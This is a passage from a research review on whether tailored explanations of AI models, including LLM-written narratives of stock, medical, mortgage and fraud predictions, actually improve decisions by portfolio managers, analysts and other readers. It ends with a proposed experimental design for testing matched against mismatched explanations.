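*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a portfolio manager's concerns. It describes a model trained to forecast next month's stock returns from 30 features covering prices, momentum, volatility and trading. The training data ran from 1995 to 2009, and the test data from January 2012 to November 2023. The forecasts were weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.036 between forecast and actual returns.

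The narratives covered the forecasts and how the model's use of its features had changed over six months. For each month, the researchers averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values over all stocks and converted the averages to shares of their total. Suppose momentum's share was 18%, 21%, 20%, 23%, 22% and 25%, while volatility's fell from 24% to 21%. A narrator would have to work out from these shares that momentum had gained seven percentage points and overtaken volatility before it could report the change.

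Kim and colleagues varied how much of this work ordinary software did beforehand. Each narrative came with a list of its factual claims in a fixed format, which a program compared with the evidence. These are the results for the largest narrator, Qwen3-32B:

| Evidence in the prompt | Claims matching the evidence | Trends correct | Comparisons between features correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and current SHAP values only | 0.910 | – | – |
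| Plus six months of raw shares | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.525 |
| Plus calculated changes and trends | 0.903 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| Plus which features overtook which | 0.996 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Plus similar past periods | 0.989 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Adding the raw history made the narrator less reliable, because it drew wrong conclusions from the numbers. When software calculated the trends and comparisons first, almost every claim matched. The smaller Qwen3 models also improved overall, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.656 to 0.544. Fewer than half of its answers were in the required format, which makes that comparison unreliable.

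The scores cover only the list of claims. To check the prose, the researchers had a stronger language model, Claude Opus 5, read 400 narratives written with all the calculated evidence. In 399 of them, it could tell from the text whether a feature's importance had risen or fallen. But it gave the narratives only about 2 out of 5 for synthesis, or how well they combined the facts into an interpretation. A portfolio manager would get an accurate list of changes but little help in judging what they mean together.

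To provide some context, the software searched for past months when feature importance had changed in a similar way, and reported how well the model had forecast then and what the market did next. Ten people with an interest in investing but no expertise each rated narratives for two cases, with and without this history. The average rating over five questions was higher with the history (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.16), as was the rating for usefulness in decisions (3.80, compared with 3.35).

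With only 20 ratings per version, the difference could be due to chance. The history also had little value as a forecast. In the validation period, using the returns that followed the similar periods to predict the next month's market return gave an average error of 4.00 percentage points, compared with 4.04 for periods chosen at random. Readers may therefore have found the narratives more useful because of information that hardly helped to predict market returns.

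*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a paper on money-mule accounts, points out that earlier research mostly judged the writing in narratives rather than whether they improve decisions. Lukassen and colleagues make the same point.

### One record, three readers

Kim and colleagues wrote for one kind of reader, while Musicco and colleagues used forecasts of diabetes and stroke to test whether a system can adapt the same evidence to several. Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, wrote the texts, and a second model, Gemma 4, reviewed each one and could send it back up to twice. In one case, Gemma 4 rejected a patient's narrative that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive stroke forecast, although that feature had lowered the forecast.

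Three other language models ranked the five-step system's explanations against those from simpler systems, including a single prompt that named the intended reader. The five-step system ranked first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, behind two single prompts, probably because their explanations included more numbers. A firm may therefore not need an elaborate system to write for its model developers.

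The rankings also show that a narrative written for one reader can suit another poorly. The version written for patients would beat an average competitor in more than 99% of comparisons when the judges ranked texts for patients, but in fewer than 1% when they ranked them for data scientists.

The judges' favourite text for patients was also the least faithful. It preserved only 70% of the directions, compared with 99% for a single prompt written for patients. The text may have omitted some of the other 30% rather than reversed them, since the scoring seems to count omissions as failures. The system also moved features that patients could change, such as body mass index, higher in the list. That may help a patient, but it will mislead a reader who assumes the first reason is the most important.

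Fifteen people from the intended audiences rated the system's narratives. Clinicians gave them 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness, data scientists 3.6 and patients 3.5. The survey included only five people per group and no competing texts, so it can't show that the extra steps helped.

### When a language model explains its own decision

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a language model to decide on mortgage applications itself and explain its decisions to loan officers and applicants. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model, and US mortgage records from 2024. The training had three stages:

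1. The model learned to imitate explanations and decisions written by GPT-5.
2. It received a reward whenever its decision matched the lender's real one.
3. It received rewards for polite notes to applicants at or below an eighth-grade reading level. This stage changed a separate set of parameters, so that tone would not affect decisions.

The model's decisions for loan officers matched the lenders' in 84.5% of cases, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5 and 87.5% for a conventional model made of decision trees. Three mortgage professionals preferred its explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public preferred its notes in 78% of 536 comparisons. Some of this preference may be due to the trained model's better decisions, because the untrained model matched the lenders 63% of the time.

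The model writes its explanation before its decision, so the explanation can influence the decision. But that doesn't prove the stated reasons were the real ones, and the record contains no SHAP values to compare them with. The researchers could have tested this by changing a fact cited in the explanation and seeing whether the decision changed.

The advice to applicants has a similar weakness. Its rating for practical next steps rose from 3.44 to 4.05 out of 5, but that rating measured whether the steps seemed concrete and doable. A counterfactual explanation would also have to show that taking those steps would change the model's decision.

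Training for tone did affect the decisions in the applicant version. Cheng and colleagues describe its performance as essentially unchanged, and its F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, stayed at 0.893. But the two kinds of error moved in opposite directions. Lenders approved about 75% of the applications, so the reported figures imply these results for every 1,000:

| Version | Applications approved | Approved although the lender refused |
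|---|---|---|
| Loan officer's | 739 | 72 |
| Applicant's, before tone training | 742 | 76 |
| Applicant's, after tone training | 874 | 149 |

The friendlier model approved many more people. If a lender used both final models, at least 135 of every 1,000 applicants would get an approval note while the loan officer's model recommended refusal. The lender could avoid this by making each decision once and giving it to both models as a fixed input.

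## Do explanations fitted to the reader improve decisions?

A portfolio manager can enjoy an explanation, learn from it how the model works, come to trust the forecast, and still make the same bad trade they would have made without it. Many experiments measure only one of these effects, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

### Liking, understanding, trusting and deciding better

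Take the forecast of 1.3% for stock E. If a researcher asks the manager to rate the explanation from 1 to 5, the answer measures liking. To measure understanding, the researcher could ask what the model would forecast if E's earnings surprise were 2 instead of 4. (The answer is 0.9%.)

People can say they trust a model and then ignore it, so how far they move towards its forecast is a better measure of trust. Suppose a portfolio manager expects a return of 0.5%, sees a forecast of 1.3%, and then revises the estimate to 1.1%. The manager has moved 0.6 percentage points out of a possible 0.8, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.75.

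None of these measures shows whether following the forecast was a good idea. For that, the researcher needs to know which forecasts were right. Suppose a manager sees 100 forecasts of whether a stock will rise or fall, 60 of them right, and either follows or reverses each one:

| Explanation | Right forecasts followed | Wrong forecasts reversed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 54 |
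| Persuasive | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58 |
| Informative | 48 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 70 |

The persuasive explanation raises trust the most, increasing the number of forecasts the manager follows from 70 to 90. It also improves decisions slightly, but only because this model is right more than half the time. The manager would have done even better by following every forecast without reading an explanation. Only the informative explanation leads to appropriate reliance, following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

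The explanations people find most satisfying may not be the ones that help them most. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of forecasts about business processes. Participants were most satisfied with explanations in the form of rules, but counterfactual explanations helped them do the task better, even though participants found them harder to understand. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared two assistants for trading decisions. Confidence in the decisions, which does not show whether the trades were better, was 86% with an assistant that recommended trades and 67% with one that built on the user's own reasoning.

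### A test for each audience

A fair test uses the decision that the reader actually has to make:

| Audience | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Planted bugs found, false alarms, time taken | Whether the explanation matches the developer's expectations |
| Portfolio manager | Sound forecasts followed, faulty ones overruled, risk-adjusted return | How often the manager follows the model |
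| Independent checker | Faulty or altered models detected, sound models wrongly rejected | How complete the documentation looks |
| Customer | Data errors corrected, later applications approved and loans repaid | How clear the customer finds the letter |

Each test has to count false alarms as well as successes. A checker who rejects every model will catch every faulty one.

Arsenault and colleagues demand criteria that don't depend on the user's opinion, which makes sense because people can easily like an explanation that doesn't help them. A researcher can test an explanation objectively by scoring users' decisions instead of asking for their opinions. The result still depends on who the user is, because an explanation that helps a manager overrule bad forecasts may do nothing for a developer.

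Their survey allows for this by suggesting that explanations be measured by their effect on a real task, as well as by criteria such as comprehensibility and faithfulness. It cites an experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023) in which explanations made people perform worse when the AI had low confidence in its prediction. When confidence was high, people did better when shown the important features or a rule than when shown similar examples.

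Readers' opinions of an explanation still have some value. A busy manager won't read an explanation they dislike, and a customer is entitled to a letter they can understand, whether or not it changes what they do next. A firm can therefore use ratings to help reject bad explanations, but it can't tell from ratings alone whether a popular explanation improves decisions.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

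Some of the strongest evidence from finance professionals comes from fraud analysts who review card payments. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three of these analysts on real payments to an online retailer. They reviewed only payments for which the retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. They first saw the payment data alone, then with the model's fraud score added, and finally with the six features that contributed most to the score added as well. One of three explanation methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter) identified those features.

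A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) published a more realistic version of the experiment with the same analysts, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The second experiment reduced the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, the true rate among doubtful payments. It also let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague and used 500 payments per condition instead of 200 or 300. Finally, it added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

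| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
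| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In 2021, all three kinds of explanation seemed to restore some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they were shown the score, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Accuracy also stayed below what the analysts had achieved without the model. A firm that compared only the second and third rows could have concluded that SHAP was worth buying.

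In 2022, explanations did not significantly improve on the score alone by any measure, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random features did about as well as real explanations. But the analysts felt better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They also lost the most revenue with LIME, although that difference could be due to chance.

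The last column accounts for the cost of each mistake to the retailer. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimate that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300 in the long run, while blocking a genuine one costs about $80. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally. With a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and genuine orders were the same size, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

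Three analysts is a very small sample. Both experiments also presented the information in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. The analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time the random and irrelevant features appeared. The explanations were standard lists of features, not designed around the analysts' work. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the lists helped direct their attention but left considerable room for improvement. The results therefore count against standard explanations, but they don't show that explanations fitted to the reader would fail.

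A more recent audit, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It analysed 3,735 interactions between people and AI to see how well the usual benchmarks for SHAP-style explanations predict how useful the explanations are to people. The explanations consistently made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

### Narratives with language models as judges

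*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether written narratives do any better. The readers were language models, not people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote narratives from the SHAP values for 60 weekly electricity forecasts for one household near Paris. The researchers used a type of narrative that had scored well for quality in their earlier work. The same two models then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

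| Judge's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with swapped narratives | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
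| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The judges always had the SHAP values, so the experiments tested what the narratives added. In the fourth task, only the earlier weeks had narratives.

None of the improvements in the table was statistically significant. Some were also too small to mean much, since the judges' accuracy without a narrative differed by 3.3 points between the first two rows, even though they had the same information in both. The experiments don't rule out a useful gain, though. In the fourth task, the results were compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large improvement.

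The second experiment also gave some judges a narrative about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. This is plausible, but the increases were small, and the increase with the wrong narrative was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

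The last two rows matter most for a manager or checker. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The model made a forecast from the false figures, and the narrative accurately described how it did so. Similarly, if stock E's earnings surprise had a misplaced decimal point, the SHAP values would accurately explain a forecast that nobody should use.

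The judges detected 30% of these unreliable forecasts without narratives, but only 15% with them. With narratives, they also raised fewer false alarms about sound forecasts. By the paper's estimates, narratives cut the odds of an alarm by about two-thirds for both unreliable and sound forecasts. So the narratives seem to have made the judges less suspicious in general, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad.

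Whether that does harm depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If 20 of 1,000 forecasts were unreliable, judges without narratives would catch six of them and raise 49 false alarms, while judges with narratives would catch three and raise about 16. With narratives, a firm would avoid about 33 needless checks but miss three more bad forecasts, which could leave it worse off if one of them led to a large trade.

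Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would reassure people even more easily than it did the language models, but they did not test people. Both models are well behind the best current ones, which might detect that a household's winter consumption was far too low. The narratives were written for non-experts in general, so the study compares having a narrative with having none, rather than comparing narratives that suit the reader well or badly.

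### A trading game with selected explanations

In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) gave Japanese online workers three million virtual yen to trade one real stock over 60 simulated days. Each day, participants placed an order, saw a model's forecast based on price charts, and could then change their order. The forecast gave the chances that the price would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2%, or do neither.

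The nine explanations available each day were three images highlighting parts of the chart and six sentences by GPT-4V, an older language model that could read images. GPT-4V had to use the chart to justify each of the three possible outcomes, so its sentences were arguments for an outcome, not the forecasting model's reasons.

In the first experiment, 242 people finished the game. They traded either in a period when the model was right 75% of the time or in one when it was right 33% of the time, no better than chance. In the accurate period, people who saw explanations for only the most likely outcome earned more than those who saw all nine explanations. In the inaccurate period, people who saw all nine did best, perhaps because arguments for every outcome made them less willing to follow a bad forecast.

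The second experiment, in a sense, fitted the explanations to the trader. A program predicted how each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine explanations would change the participant's order, then showed the combination most likely to bring that order close to the one an AI trading program rated best. In the accurate period, the 39 participants who finished generally earned more than people in the earlier groups, but in the inaccurate period, the 35 who finished earned less than people who had seen all nine explanations.

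This kind of fitting makes an explanation more persuasive, so it helps only when the advice is good. Fukuchi and Yamada chose the model's most accurate 60 days in hindsight, but a real manager wouldn't know whether they were in such a period, and the model's usual accuracy was 47%. All participants in a period also traded the same stock on the same days, so the result could depend on one unusual run of prices.

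Traders also reacted differently to the same guidance. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), Fukuchi and Yamada looked again at 51 people who had played a similar 45-day game in which a robot emphasised some explanations, and found four patterns of behaviour. The 16 people who followed the AI closely earned the most. Next were 10 cautious people who made few trades, then 14 who followed the AI more closely but too late, and finally 11 who tended to trade against it at first. All 51 had the same role, so job title alone would not have predicted who would benefit.

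### Do example summaries help people understand a stock model?

Some explanations show a reader examples of a model's forecasts instead of listing features. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method for choosing these examples. The method looks for events that matter to the user, such as sudden price changes, and avoids picking several of the same kind.

They tested it on 103 science and engineering students, using share prices for Microsoft, Amazon and General Electric. Each student saw six examples of forecasts by a simple model that repeated the previous price with some random noise, then tried four times to pick that model's forecasts from three options. Students who saw examples chosen by the new method were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for an older method and 33% for guessing. The difference between the methods was not quite statistically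 significant (p = 0.08), though students rated the new method's sets of examples as more complete.

This is a good test of understanding, and the knowledge could be valuable. A manager who realised that a model just repeated the last price would probably stop paying for it. But the students made no investment decisions, so the study doesn't show whether examples improve them. Every group also saw examples, so it doesn't show how much the examples taught the students.

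Most studies use students or online workers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 experiments on how people rely on AI used lay people or crowd workers.

### Has anyone compared a matched explanation with a mismatched one?

A direct test of whether fitting an explanation to the reader improves decisions would give the same reader one explanation made for their decision and one made for somebody else's. No published experiment seems to have done this with finance professionals. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) discusses "mismatched explanations", but defines them by whether the format meets the user's expectations, which is closer to whether users like an explanation than to whether it helps them decide better.

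Several experiments come close to testing this. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gave people deciding on loans one of four types of explanation, the AI's prediction alone, or no AI help. The experiment can show which type of explanation works best for loan decisions, but not whether readers with a different task need a different type.

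*Mind the Prompt* (2026) adapted explanations of automated plans to different kinds of readers. Participants tended to say the adapted versions helped them understand more. In a construction example, they correctly guessed the intended reader 49.8% of the time, well above chance. The study did not measure decisions, and none of its participants had expertise in finance.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct test in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They asked 1,511 people online to predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants could revise each prediction after seeing the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate. Some also saw a local explanation, some a global one and some neither. The local explanation should have suited the task better, since participants judged one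 couple at a time. But neither kind detectably improved accuracy, and they did not differ in their effect on trust.

This is evidence against the idea that local explanations help with any individual decision. But the participants saw the same ages and ratings as the model, so they had little way to tell when it was wrong. Local explanations may help only readers who can check them against information the model lacks, such as a portfolio manager who knows about the headquarters sale behind stock E's earnings.

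In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested explanations fitted to the reader on an investment decision. They asked 240 people to rank three unnamed drug-company stocks, discuss the ranking with an AI, and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their personal circumstances and values but kept the evidence and recommended ranking the same. Separately, the AI matched its style to the personality of half the participants.

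Fitting the arguments to the reader raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved their rankings closer to the AI's. Matching the style had no reliable effect. Participants who got fitted arguments felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, correct or intelligent. A firm that relied on those ratings of the AI would have missed the change in behaviour.

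The fitted arguments changed participants' decisions but didn't improve them. The researchers had chosen three similarly attractive stocks, and the AI argued for a ranking assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. Fitting an explanation to a person's values mostly makes the argument more appealing, while fitting it to their decision should give them information they can use.

### How to run the missing test

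A direct test could use one forecasting model, two audiences and two explanations. Portfolio managers would look for faulty forecasts, and developers would look for bugs. Everyone would get local reasons grouped by theme for some cases and global charts for others, with half the people starting on each. If fitting works, the results might look like these invented ones:

| Reader and task | With local reasons | With global charts |
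|---|---|---|
| Managers: faulty forecasts overruled | 60% | 30% |
| Developers: planted bugs found | 40% | 70% |

The better explanation depended on the reader. This result matters because, if local reasons had worked best for both groups, the firm wouldn't need a second kind of explanation.

The two explanations should be equally accurate and take about the same time to read. Two more conditions would help. In one, managers would see only the forecast, to test whether either explanation helps. In the other, they would see an explanation of a different stock, to test whether any text would have the same effect. The researchers would also have to count how often managers overruled sound forecasts, which the table leaves out.

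### Why investment returns make a poor yardstick

Giving managers different explanations and comparing their returns could take decades to show which explanations work better. Suppose better explanations would add 0.2 percentage points a month to a fund's return, a large gain of more than 2 percentage points a year. If the monthly difference in return between two otherwise similar funds had a standard deviation of two percentage points, researchers would need about 784 months, or 65 years, of results for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level.

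Adding more managers helps less than it seems. If 50 managers own similar stocks, one market crash affects them all, much as everyone in the trading game faced the same run of prices. Over several decades, the model, the managers and the market would all change.

Noise also hides individual mistakes. Suppose the manager misses the misplaced decimal point that raised stock E's forecast from 0.58% to 1.3%, and buys E instead of a stock with a correct forecast of 1.0%. The mistake lowers the expected return by 0.42 points. But if each stock's monthly return varies independently by ten points around its expected value, E will still beat the other stock in about 49% of months. A researcher who looked only at returns would count the mistake as a success almost half the time.

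Ahn and colleagues found that showing people the outcome after each prediction raised their trust in the AI more reliably than explanations did. It also made their reactions more extreme. The share of predictions that went beyond the AI's own rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from its advice doubled to about 7%. In a market, where good forecasts often lose money, a manager could easily misjudge a model from a few months of outcomes.

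Planting known faults in the forecasts avoids much of this problem, because researchers can score a decision without waiting for the market. If managers overruled 30% of faulty forecasts with one type of explanation and 60% with another, researchers would need about 40 faulty forecasts for each type to detect the difference. Twenty managers would be enough if, for each type of explanation, each manager reviewed 40 forecasts, two of them faulty.

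The faults have to be realistic and rare. Managers who expect a fault in every second forecast will look harder than they do at work. The fraud experiments gave different results partly because the share of fraudulent payments changed. A simulated market with known expected returns would also let researchers calculate how much money each mistake loses. The test would still show only that an explanation helps managers catch certain faults. The money saved depends on how often those faults occur in the firm's own forecasts, and its developers would have to estimate that frequency from past errors.
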